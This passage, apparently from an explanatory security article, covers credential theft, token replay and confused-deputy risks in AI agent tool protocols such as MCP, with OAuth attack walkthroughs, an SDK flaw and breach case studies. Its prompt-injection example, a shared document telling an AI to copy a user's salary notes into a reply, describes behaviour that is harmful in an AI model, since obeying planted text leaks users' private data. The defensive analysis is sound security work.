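# Credential theft, token replay and the confused deputy in agent tool protocols

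## How an agent is given permission to use a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to outside tools for a user, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or send a payment. The service behind each tool nearly always decides whether to accept a call based on a credential, which is a password, key or token that the agent's software sends with its request. An attacker can steal a credential. Someone can also present a valid token a second time, or at a service it wasn't issued for, which engineers call token replay. Or an attacker can get the program that holds a credential to misuse it, without stealing it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it is led to use its own privileges for someone who lacks them.

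Agents commonly reach their tools through a tool protocol, a shared format for listing and calling the tools a service offers. The main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The project's blog post announcing the July 2026 version reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the figure above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Automated builds download the same libraries repeatedly, so neither figure counts users, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

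### The parties

Dana wants the agent application on her laptop to find out what her team decided about the budget in March. She keeps her meeting notes with an online notes company, which runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The tools here are `search_notes` and `read_note`. When the language model's output calls for one of them, a component of the agent application called the MCP client sends the request to the server. The note files are in Dana's account at a separate storage service, which has its own sign-in page and rules and may have been built without MCP in mind. Each search therefore takes two hops, from the MCP client to the notes server and from the notes server to the storage service, and each hop needs its own credential.

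There is also an authorization server, which signs the user in, asks for consent and issues tokens. Under the roles on the official Model Context Protocol authorization page, the notes company may run this server itself or leave it to a separate provider. The storage service has an authorization server too, quite possibly from a different company.

Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorization determines what they may do. Dana authenticates when she types her password, and she authorizes her agent when she presses "Allow" on the next page. The authorization server then issues an access token, which the MCP client presents with each request to show what it may do. The token's scope is the list of permissions attached to it (`notes:read` without `notes:write`, for example), and its audience is the service it was issued for. MCP's access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which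 work for whoever holds them, with no further proof.

MCP takes these roles from OAuth, a framework that websites have used for more than a decade to let one program act for a user at another site without learning the user's password. Knowing whether the person at the keyboard is Dana is a separate matter, which the charter of an MCP interest group leaves to the application. A token therefore represents whoever signed in at the browser, even if a colleague is now using the laptop.

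### Local servers and remote servers

Dana could instead install a notes server on her own machine. The agent application would then start the server as a program and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. For such servers, the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page advises against the OAuth sign-in and recommends that they take credentials from the environment. The credential is often stored in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Dana pastes a key for the storage service into the agent's configuration file, the application passes the key to the server, and the server keeps using it until somebody cancels it. The protocol's tutorial, *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, also allows local servers to use other methods, including a browser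 sign-in.

This is convenient, and it removes the need for a credential on the first hop, because the client and the server run on one machine under one user. But Dana never sees a consent page listing the permissions she is granting, and the key she pasted may give access to her whole storage account when the server needs only one folder. The server also runs with the same rights as her own account on the laptop. This kind of privilege, which applies to whatever a program does without the request naming it, is called ambient authority.

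A remote server, by contrast, has a public address where anyone can send it HTTP requests, so it must determine on whose behalf each request is made. MCP's OAuth rules are meant for this case.

### A first sign-in, step by step

Suppose Dana has just typed the notes server's address into her agent. The MCP client sends a request with no token, and the notes server refuses it with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized". The response's header contains the address of a metadata file and, if the operators follow the specification's recommendation, the scope the request needs.

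The client fetches the file, which must list at least one authorization server. If the header lacks the file's address, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) has the client look in fixed places on the notes server. The client then fetches a second file, from the authorization server, with the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens. That file also contains the authorization server's identifier, called its issuer, and the client must discard the file if this differs from the identifier it used to find the file. So far, the client has relied on the notes server, which it may never have dealt with before, to learn where to send Dana.

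The authorization server in turn needs to know which program is asking. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* page gives three ways for a client to identify itself, in order of preference:

1. Pre-registration, in which the agent's maker has arranged an identifier with this authorization server in advance.
2. A client ID metadata document, a file at a web address that the client's maker controls, where the address itself serves as the identifier. The file gives the client's name and its redirect URIs, the addresses to which the authorization server may send the browser after sign-in. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the file's address exactly, and checks that the redirect URI in the request is on the list.
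3. Dynamic client registration, in which any client posts its name and redirect URIs and automatically receives an identifier.

If none of these works, the client asks the user to type the details in. A metadata document at least ties the identifier to a domain that somebody controls, whereas dynamic registration lets any program choose any name. The July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it available for older authorization servers.

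Before it opens Dana's browser, the client prepares a check with the name PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a long random string, the verifier *v*, keeps it to itself, and computes a challenge *c*:

*c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so anyone with *v* can compute *c*, but nobody can feasibly compute *v* from *c*. BASE64URL only encodes the result in characters that are safe to use in a web address.

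The browser now opens the authorization server's sign-in page. The client's request includes its identifier, its redirect URI, the scope it wants, the challenge *c*, and a `resource` parameter that identifies the notes server as the place where the client intends to use the token. Dana enters her password on the authorization server's page, so the agent never handles it. She then reads a notice that the agent wants to read her notes, and agrees.

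The authorization server then redirects her browser to the redirect URI with a short-lived, single-use authorization code. For a desktop agent, that URI typically points to the laptop itself, where the client is listening. If the reply names an issuer, the client checks that it is the one it expected. The client then sends the code, *v* and the `resource` parameter to the authorization server, which computes BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)) and compares it with the *c* it received earlier. The server issues the access token only if the two match. It may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens, so that Dana does not have to sign in again every hour.

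The sign-in uses *v* and *c* because the code passes through the browser, where other software may see it. A thief who has the code but not *v* cannot exchange it for a token. A desktop application has little else to offer as proof, since every customer downloads the same copy and any secret inside it would soon be public. In the sample metadata document on the registration page, the client is set to use no authentication when it collects the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* page therefore requires MCP clients to use PKCE and to refuse to proceed if the authorization server's metadata does not advertise support for it. PKCE proves only that the program collecting the token is the one that began the sign-in. That program may still be dishonest, and PKCE does not protect the token once it has been issued.

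The client can now make its first tool call. In the format of July 2026, and without a block of metadata that describes the client, the message looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_notes

{"jsonrpc":"2.0", "id":1, "method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search_notes",
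           "arguments":{"q":"budget March"}}}
```

The third line is the only part of the request that carries Dana's permission. The client must send it with every request, and the specification forbids putting the token in the URL, where logs would tend to record it. The message doesn't record why the model made the call, so the notes server can't distinguish a search Dana asked for from one the model made because of a sentence in some document.

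Permissions can grow after the first sign-in. If Dana later asks her agent to correct a note, the server should answer with status 403 and name the missing scope, and the client can go back to the authorization server for a wider token. The client requests the scopes it asked for before plus the new one, so the replacement token covers both reading and writing. At the first sign-in, if the server's refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata file because, according to the November 2025 Model Context Protocol page, general-purpose clients have too little information about any particular service to choose. The list is meant to be minimal, but the server's operator writes it.

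### What a token contains

A client can treat a token as a string of characters without understanding it. Many authorization servers use the JSON Web Token format, which has a readable body and a digital signature. Each entry in the body is called a claim. The tutorial decodes a sample token. Dana's token would have the same main claims, shown here with shortened addresses and with clock times instead of seconds since 1970.

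| Claim | Meaning | Dana's token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the issuer, i.e. the authorization server | `auth.notes.example` |
| `sub` | the user, under the issuer's own numbering | `user-4471` |
| `aud` | the audience | `notes.example/mcp` |
| `azp` | the client that obtained the token | the agent's client identifier |
| `scope` | the permissions | `notes:read` |
| `iat`, `exp` | time of issue and time of expiry | 09:00, 10:00 |

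The signature makes any change to the claims detectable, so Dana's agent cannot give itself `notes:write`. Anyone who holds the token can still read the claims. The notes server can verify the signature itself or, as the tutorial's example code does, ask the authorization server whether the token is still active. It must also confirm that the token's audience is its own address. The `azp` claim records which client obtained the token, in this case Dana's agent. It does not restrict a bearer token to that client, because the notes server cannot tell which program sent the token.

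Expiry limits the damage from a leaked token, and token lifetimes vary in practice. The tutorial includes a sample message whose token lasts an hour, and it decodes another sample token that lasts sixty seconds.

### The second hop

Dana's token has got the request to the notes server, but the files are at the storage service. The notes server, which has so far checked tokens, now needs one of its own as a client of the storage service. An MCP server that acts as a client of a third-party service on its users' behalf is called an MCP proxy. To get this token, the notes company registers with the storage service's authorization server, and Dana signs in a second time, at the storage service, where she agrees that the notes company may read her files. The notes server can prompt her for this in the middle of a tool call. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), servers have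 been able to direct users to a web page for such a step since November 2025. Under the July 2026 rules, the client repeats the original call once she has finished.

The notes server now holds a storage token for Dana, and her agent never sees it. The token for the upstream service must be a separate one, issued by that service's own authorization server. The security page prohibits token passthrough, in which the notes server would instead forward the token it received from the MCP client.

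Two tokens therefore represent Dana, with different audiences and scopes, and the protocol does not tie one scope to the other. Her agent's token may permit only reading notes, while the notes server's storage token gives access to every file in her account. The notes server's own code must then keep a read-only request from doing more than reading notes. The company also accumulates a storage token for each customer who connects an account or, in a cruder design, uses one powerful key for all of them.

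### How the rules changed

When MCP began, its core specification did not cover authentication or authorization, and clients and servers could negotiate their own schemes (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), in which the client looked for the sign-in addresses on the MCP server itself. Every team that wanted to offer a few tools therefore had to do the work of an authorization server. Three months later, the specification moved token issuance and user sign-in from MCP servers to a dedicated authorization server (Parecki, 2025).

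| Version | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules in the core; custom schemes allowed |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization server; clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents recommended; servers can ask for further scopes as the need arises |
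| July 2026 | Each request stands alone, without a session; clients check the issuer and keep credentials from different issuers apart; dynamic registration deprecated |

Several versions of the protocol are in use at once, so Dana's agent and her notes server may well follow rules from different years. In January, Stack Overflow's developer guide *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026 require at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so dynamic registration will stay in the specification until at least the summer of 2027.

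Authorization has remained optional in MCP since the June 2025 edition of the authorization page (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so a remote server can answer every caller without asking for a token and still comply. HTTP implementations that support authorization "should" conform to the page, which in internet standards means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. The tutorial strongly recommends authorization for any server that accesses a user's own data.

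### Agents that call other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. It has no sign-in sequence. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills and lists the kinds of credential it accepts, such as an API key or an OAuth token. The calling program obtains a suitable credential outside the protocol and sends it in the HTTP headers of each request, and the receiving agent must check it. If the receiving agent finds partway through that it needs another credential, such as one for Dana's storage account, it can mark the task as waiting for authorization until the caller supplies one. A2A therefore also involves the second hop, but leaves more of it to the people who build the agents.

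### Who might attack

The simplest attack is to steal stored tokens and keys. These are kept in the agent's files on the laptop, in the notes server's database and sometimes in the server's logs. The server treats requests made with a stolen bearer token as legitimate because it checks only the token.

A malicious server can collect the tokens that clients send it. Dana might connect her agent to a free transcription tool whose operator keeps whatever the client sends. If one of those tokens also works at the notes company, the operator can read her notes. The Model Context Protocol's June *Key Changes* (2025) gives this as the reason clients must name the service they want a token for. The operator can also try to trick the client into handing over an authorization code from an honest authorization server, which the issuer check is meant to prevent.

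A malicious client imitates a well-known agent or tries to obtain Dana's permission without her noticing. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page describes an attack on MCP proxies in which such a client obtains an authorization code without the user's proper consent.

The last attacker needs no credential and never connects to anything. He only writes text that the agent will read. Somebody shares a document with Dana, and one paragraph in it tells any AI system reading the page to look up her salary notes and copy them into a reply. When the model treats that paragraph as an instruction, that is a prompt injection. By then the sign-in has worked correctly, the token is valid and has the right audience and scope, and the request comes from the client that Dana approved.

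## Credential theft

Credential theft means getting a copy of a working secret, such as a key, a token or an authorization code, from someone who did not intend to hand it over. Guessing a secret is a different attack. An attacker who guesses Dana's password has to try candidates at a sign-in page, where the authorization server can count the failures and lock him out. Guessing a token is hopeless, because tokens are long random strings or carry a signature. Tricking Dana into pressing "Allow" for a dishonest program is also a separate attack, because the authorization server issues a new token to that program and the token held by Dana's agent is not copied. If an employee of the notes company reads her files with the storage token she gave the company, the company is misusing a credential it holds legitimately, and storing the token more carefully would not have prevented that.

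### Why a stolen token works

According to the Model Context Protocol's security page, requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. A copied token has the same signature, expiry, audience and scope as the original, so it passes the same checks. If using the token also required proof of a private key, the copy alone would be of little use to the thief.

The server also receives other information, such as the network address a request comes from and the time of day, and web services often use such signs to spot intruders. They probably help less with agents, because a thief's activity can look like an agent's normal work. A person reads a few notes during office hours, but an agent may run forty searches in a minute at three in the morning because Dana scheduled a task.

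The security page requires clients and servers to store tokens securely and recommends that access tokens be short-lived. For public clients, meaning programs like Dana's desktop agent that cannot keep a secret of their own, it requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief copies Dana's refresh token and uses it first, her agent's next attempt fails, giving the server a sign that two parties hold the same token. The server gets no such sign when someone copies an API key pasted into a file.

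### Keys in files

When Dana pastes a storage key into her agent's configuration file for a local server, the key is stored as plain text. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the file in which Anthropic's Claude Desktop keeps its list of servers had permissions that let any user or program on the machine read it. Stricter permissions would keep out other accounts on a shared computer. They would do little against a malicious program that Dana starts herself, because it runs with her permissions and can open any file she can.

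The Model Context Protocol recommends passing the key to local servers through the environment, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the agent application usually reads the key from that same file first.

Astrix Security, which sells tools for managing the credentials that software uses, has tried to count how many servers work this way. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes how the company's researchers collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers. They relied on each repository's README and did not read the code. A language model sorted the credentials mentioned in the READMEs into four groups: API keys, access tokens (including the personal access tokens that users create by hand), OAuth, and unknown.

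According to the survey, 88% of servers require credentials. About 53% use API keys or access tokens, which Skverer groups together as long-lived, rarely changed secrets, and 8.5% use OAuth. The other 26.4% mention credentials whose type the model could not determine. These shares add up to 88%, so they must be shares of all servers. Among the servers whose credential type the model did identify, roughly six in seven use a static secret. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server through an environment variable. One of the report's headings gives this figure as 79% of all servers, which the data does not support.

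The headline figure of 5,200 servers is also too high. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, which leaves perhaps 3,600. The sample leans towards popular projects, because GitHub's search interface returns only the first 1,000 results for a query and the researchers sorted by popularity. Skverer concedes that the language model was probably less accurate at judging whether a server needs credentials than at the other questions, and that it could not tell sensitive tools from harmless ones. A README can also be out of date. These problems don't make it likely that OAuth is the norm, but the percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The percentages also describe open-source servers in 2025, not the remote services that companies run with private code.

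Astrix released a free tool alongside the survey. It fetches a secret from Amazon's secrets vault when a server starts and places it in the server's environment, so no copy remains in the configuration file. Skverer acknowledges that the secret still grants as much access and lasts as long as before. The laptop also still needs a credential to open the vault, so a thief with full access to Dana's account may take that one first.

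### Logs, packages and conversations

A remote notes server takes Dana's storage token off her laptop, but the server has to store the token between calls. It also receives her agent's access token with every request. If a developer turns on full logging to track down a fault, the log file fills with working tokens. Staff who cannot open the token database may be able to read the logs, and so may an outside company that analyses them. The protocol bans tokens in web addresses, but a developer can still log the header that carries the access token.

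The server program itself can steal credentials. Many configuration files start a local server with a command that downloads its package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and runs it. If the command doesn't specify a version, it downloads the newest one. An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can publish a version that reads the environment variables and sends them to the attacker, and Dana's next session will run it without prompting her. The vendor site MCProtect cites two cases of attackers exploiting this pattern. One was a package named postmark-mcp that imitated a genuine one, and the other was a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE with at least 19 malicious packages. This is a vendor's account and should be treated as a lead. Specifying an exact version, as MCProtect recommends, protects Dana from a later takeover but not from a package that was already malicious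 when she installed it.

Secrets also end up in the text that the model reads. Trail of Bits found that users often type credentials into the chat and rely on the model to pass them to the right server. One add-on, Superargs, was built for this practice. These credentials then stay in the conversation history, where a malicious server connected to the same agent can steal them. A prompt injection in a shared document could also target this history. Tokens that the MCP client obtains through a browser sign-in are safer in this respect, because the client attaches them to requests itself and the model doesn't need to see them.

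### Addresses a client should not fetch

During sign-in, the client fetches files from addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server can supply an address that the client can reach but the attacker cannot. For example, cloud providers let a program on a rented machine request details about that machine from a fixed internal address, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account it works under. If Dana's employer runs her agent in the cloud, a malicious server might send the client to that address. Engineers call this server-side request forgery, even though the program making the request here is a client.

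Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* summarizes an earlier finding of this kind. The official Python and TypeScript libraries, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code, fetched whatever address a server put in its refusal message without checking that the address was related to that server. Belt, an independent penetration tester, reported this to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate. The request forgery was blind, meaning the attacker learned something from timing and error messages but did not receive the fetched content. Stealing cloud credentials this way would therefore take a second weakness that sends the response back. Cloud providers can also require a special header on requests for credentials, which a plain fetch does not include.

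The same mistake can appear elsewhere. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a flaw in which the Python library, while checking the format of a tool's results, fetched addresses chosen by the server. Authorization servers face the problem too, because they fetch client ID metadata documents from addresses that strangers provide. The Model Context Protocol's security page recommends that authorization servers consider this risk.

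### Secrets sent to the wrong server

An attacker who cannot find a stored secret may be able to make the client send one. The simplest way is through a redirect, a reply that sends a program to a different address. According to GitLab, affected versions of the Python library followed redirects to any other host and sent along the client's custom headers, including API keys. For some types of redirect, they also re-sent the request body. The danger is that an attacker could induce an honest server to issue a redirect. A malicious server gains little from redirecting the client because it already has the key.

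The mix-up attack exploits a client that uses several authorization servers, one of which is malicious. Suppose the operator of the free transcription tool runs his own authorization server, and Dana connects her agent to the tool.

1. The client begins a sign-in at the operator's authorization server and records which server it is dealing with.
2. The operator's server does not show a page of its own. It redirects Dana's browser to the notes company's authorization server with a request in the name of Dana's agent, and it copies in the PKCE challenge *c* that the client had sent.
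3. Dana sees the notes company's genuine sign-in page and approves.
4. The authorization code goes to the client, which still has the operator's server on record. The client therefore sends the code there, together with the verifier *v*.
5. The operator presents the code and *v* to the notes company and receives a token for Dana's notes.

The agent's identifier must be valid at the notes company, or step 2 fails. Client ID metadata documents make that easier, because the same public identifier works at every authorization server that accepts them.

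RFC 9207, an internet standard from 2022, closes this gap by having the authorization server add its issuer identifier, `iss`, to the reply that carries the code. The client compares `iss`, character by character, with the issuer it has on record. In step 4, the reply would contain the notes company's identifier while the record contained the operator's, so the client would discard the code before sending it anywhere.

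Emily Lauber's March 2026 proposal for the Model Context Protocol to adopt the check requires clients to validate the field but only recommends that authorization servers include it, which limits the protection. If the notes company's server leaves out `iss`, the client has nothing to compare, and the operator is unlikely to advertise in his own metadata that the field should be there.

Under the July 2026 rules, clients also store each identifier, secret and token with the issuer it belongs to and don't use it with any other. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a post on the site of Permit.io, which sells access-control software, describes the benefit as less reuse of credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol, describes the July changes as refinements of existing authorization concepts. That seems right, because the mix-up attack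 is an old OAuth problem that MCP makes more pressing, since users connect one client to many servers whose operators they know little about.

### The flaw in the Python library

In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK, a widely used library for building clients and servers, disclosed a flaw that let a malicious server collect a client's credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that affected versions sent the client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to an address the attacker controlled. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, carried out the full theft in a test, obtaining a valid access token from the real sign-in service.

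The weakness was in discovery, when the client learns where to sign in. The authorization server's metadata file lists the sign-in page and the address for exchanging the code separately, so an attacker can combine a genuine sign-in page with his own address for the exchange. Dana would see the real page of a service she trusts, with the right web address and a valid certificate, and her password would go only to that service. The client would then send the code and *v* to the attacker's address. PKCE doesn't prevent this theft, because the attacker has both and can complete the exchange at the real service.

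A malicious server could get a client to send it credentials in two ways. It could name its own authorization server, or it could get the client to accept a metadata file that paired the real service's name with the attacker's address. The second way is easiest when a client still falls back on the March 2025 rules and looks for the sign-in addresses on the MCP server itself, because the malicious server then writes the whole file. Some clients run unattended, such as a nightly job that copies notes into a report, and sign in with a stored secret, so the attacker doesn't need a user to approve anything.

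No single check covers every case. The table follows from what each one compares.

| Attack | Does the issuer in the file match the address used to find it? | Does `iss` in the reply match the record? | Does the stored credential belong to this issuer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own authorization server, with a genuine sign-in page | Yes, so the attack goes through | No, if the real service sends `iss`: stopped | No, for a secret the client already holds: the secret stays put |
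| File with the real service's name and the attacker's address | No: stopped | Yes, so the attack goes through | Yes, so the attack goes through |
| Attacker's own authorization server, unattended client | Yes, so the attack goes through | There is no reply to check | No: stopped |

In the fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the client works out which service it expects before it fetches any details and refuses a file that names another one. The last row shows why upgrading alone doesn't fix the two components of the library that sign in without a person. These clients have a secret but no record of which service it belongs to, unless the developer names the service with the `issuer=` option. According to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". In version 1.30.0 the reminder is a type of warning that Python hides by default, so a developer who upgrades and sees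 no message may wrongly conclude that the job is finished.

| | |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1, and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 |
| Fixed versions | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 |
| Severity, unattended clients | 7.5 out of 10 (high) |
| Severity, sign-in with a user | 6.5 out of 10 |
| Not affected | Servers built with the library, local clients, clients that attach tokens of their own |

The Hacker News also advises developers to clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because older ones are not linked to an issuer. If a client may already have connected to an untrusted server, its owner should also replace the client secret, which a thief could otherwise keep using. On September 29 the flaw still had no number in the CVE catalogue, the public list that many companies use to decide what to patch.

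Belt described the same kind of theft before the repair, in a post written after 19 February 2026. In that attack, a file pairs a real sign-in page with the attacker's address for the exchange. Belt says that Anthropic confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate, because a public request to make the RFC 9207 check mandatory already covered it. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026), a compatibility page from a company that sells API management software, records that this version still did not validate the issuer on 31 July, three days after the new specification appeared. The version followed the November 2025 rules, so this did not violate the specification it implemented. But Zuplo also describes the 1.x line as the one most libraries pin, and the 2.x line, which had some issuer handling, was also vulnerable.

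Belt proposed also checking that every address in the file is on the same host as the issuer. This would have caught the attack Belt demonstrated, where the attacker's file was otherwise consistent. It would also reject some legitimate services. Google, for example, signs users in at one host and issues tokens from another.

### Signed statements instead of secrets

An unattended client can avoid sending a secret. It holds a private key and, at each sign-in, signs a statement containing its identifier, an expiry time and an audience (the authorization server the statement is meant for). The authorization server verifies the signature with the client's public key. A dishonest server that receives the statement never learns the private key, and an honest server should reject any statement that names a different server as its audience.

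This works only if the client fills in the audience correctly. Some clients copy it from the metadata file, and a dishonest authorization server writes its own file. It can arrange the entries so that the client signs a statement addressed to the notes company's server but sends it to the dishonest one, which immediately forwards it and signs in as the client. Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele, researchers who analyse web sign-in protocols, named this audience injection. In the table above, the file with the real service's name and the attacker's address would have the same effect on a client that copies the audience from the file. The September advisory lists the Python library's component for signed statements among the affected components.

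The remedy is for the client to set the assertion's audience field to only the issuer identifier of the authorization server it is dealing with, and for authorization servers to accept no other value there. A stolen assertion is less useful to an attacker than a stolen secret because it expires, often within minutes, though the access token obtained with it may last longer.

### Thefts from those who hold many tokens

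The largest thefts are from companies that store tokens for many customers, as the notes company does. In August 2025 a group that Google's investigators track as UNC6395 used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep records of their own clients. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) dates the activity from August 8 or earlier to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

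The thieves exported large amounts of data and then searched it for more credentials: Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. Customers had evidently written these secrets into support cases and other records. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting these credentials was the main purpose. Each stolen token could lead to more credentials, for companies and services that had no connection with Drift.

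Salesforce's core platform had no vulnerability, according to the investigators. It received valid tokens from an application that its customers had approved. The thieves left traces because they connected through the Tor anonymity network and rented servers, and some of their software used unusual names. They deleted the records of their query jobs but could not remove the underlying logs. Investigators published the IP addresses and software names so that victims could search for them, but the data had already been stolen.

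On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google widened its warning on August 28, saying the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Drift is not known to have used MCP, but the arrangement was the same as the second hop in Dana's example.

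The other case involves agents with accounts of their own. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages, attracted wide attention in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how researchers opened the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that it sends to every browser. Such a key can safely be public if the database restricts what its holder may read, but Moltbook's database did not. The researchers could read about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

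Anyone with one of those tokens could have posted and sent messages as the agent it belonged to. Fortune (2026) also reported that an attacker could have impersonated popular agents without logging in. Wiz demonstrated the access but reports no case of anyone else using it. The number of tokens overstates the number of people at risk, because about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each.

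Wiz contacted the site's maintainer on the evening of January 31, and the last table was closed a little over three hours later. The first fix blocked reading but not writing, which the researchers proved by changing a live post. An attacker could have used the same access, without a token, to put instructions into text that thousands of agents were reading. Some of the private messages contained working keys for OpenAI's service that agents had shared with one another. Securing Moltbook's database did not cancel those keys, so their owners had to replace them at OpenAI.

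## Insecure configuration: open servers and flawed sign-in

Moltbook exposed its agents' tokens because nobody had switched on a restriction, although the database software worked correctly. People use the word "vulnerability" for configuration errors like this one, programming mistakes and gaps in published standards. It helps to distinguish them because different people have to fix each kind.

A design weakness remains even when everybody follows the standard. Fett and Küsters (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, built a formal model of OAuth in which every party followed the known security advice. While trying to prove the protocol secure, they found four attacks. After repairing the protocol, they proved the security properties they wanted. The mix-up attack is a design weakness, since before RFC 9207 a client could obey every rule and still send Dana's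 authorization code to the wrong server.

A bug is a mistake in one program, as in the Python library that passed on API keys when it followed a redirect. *Cerberus* (2021) introduces a tool for finding such mistakes in OAuth server code and reports that many open-source libraries omit required security checks or implement them incorrectly.

When a configuration is insecure, the software works as written, but the operator has left a protection off or never added a check. Some cases don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

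| Case | Where it belongs | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix-up attack | Design weakness | Authors of the standard, then every client and authorization server |
| API keys sent along a redirect | Bug | The library's maintainers |
| Moltbook's readable database | Unsafe setting | The site's operator |
| Unattended clients of the Python library after the September upgrade | Bug and setting: the maintainers repaired the code, but it protects nobody until a developer names the expected service | Maintainers and each developer |
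| Authorization servers that register any redirect address | Design and setting: the standard allows it, and operators leave it on | Authors of the standard, or each operator |
| Applications that let outsiders choose which local server to start | In dispute between OX Security and Anthropic | See the end of this section |

### Servers that answer anyone

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied how remote servers check their callers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP, such as the names of its messages, and excluded ordinary web pages. After removing repeated combinations of network address and port, they had 28,715 candidates.

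A script then sent each candidate the message that traditionally opens an MCP connection and kept only those that replied in the protocol's format, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
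| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About half of the servers that ask for a credential use OAuth, far more than the 8.5% Skverer found among open-source projects, many of which people run on their own machines.

A server that offers train times or public documentation doesn't need authentication, so the 40.55% is not a measure of how many servers are insecure. Zhou and colleagues opened a random selection of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. They don't say how many they opened, so readers can't work out what share of open servers expose private data.

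One company connected an MCP server to its customer database for internal use but set up no authentication. Anyone who could reach the server could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The team reported it, and the case received a CVE number. Because authorization is optional in MCP, the server may have complied with the protocol despite its unsafe configuration.

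Whether a server requires sign-in seems to depend a good deal on where it is hosted. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compares servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers allowed unauthenticated access, compared with 35% of the others. Smithery puts a gateway with its own OAuth server in front of everything it hosts, so the study attributes the difference to the platform's defaults rather than to more careful operators. The sample is small, since seven open servers at 35% implies only about twenty servers outside Smithery. The explanation is still plausible, because developers on Smithery get sign-in without having to set it up themselves.

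### From 2,428 servers to 119

The rest of Zhou and colleagues' study concerns the servers that do use OAuth. Testing a sign-in requires a client identifier, and obtaining one by hand from thousands of operators is impractical. The team therefore kept only the 1,118 of the 2,428 servers (46%) whose metadata advertised dynamic client registration, and then removed most of those.

| Reason for removal | Servers |
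|---|---|
| Duplicates, such as several copies of one service | 387 |
| Required no authentication after all | 32 |
| Advertised registration but did not offer it | 50 |
| Connection or execution failed | 207 |
| Strict enterprise access controls | 316 |
| Replied at once, without any step by the user | 7 |
| Left for testing | 119 |

Over a third of the 1,118 servers were duplicates that the earlier comparison of addresses and ports had missed. If duplicates are as common among the other servers, the team found noticeably fewer than 7,973 distinct MCP services, and the 40.55% could be too high or too low. The search engines may also not list servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks at all.

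The team used Microsoft's VS Code Copilot as the client and recorded its traffic with Burp Suite, a program that intercepts web requests. Their software reconstructed each sign-in from the client's request, the reply with the authorization code and the exchange of the code for a token. Some flaws were detectable from this traffic alone. To test for others, the software altered a request, for instance by changing the redirect address, and recorded whether the server accepted it. The researchers judged consent pages by viewing them in a browser. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have reached another person's data.

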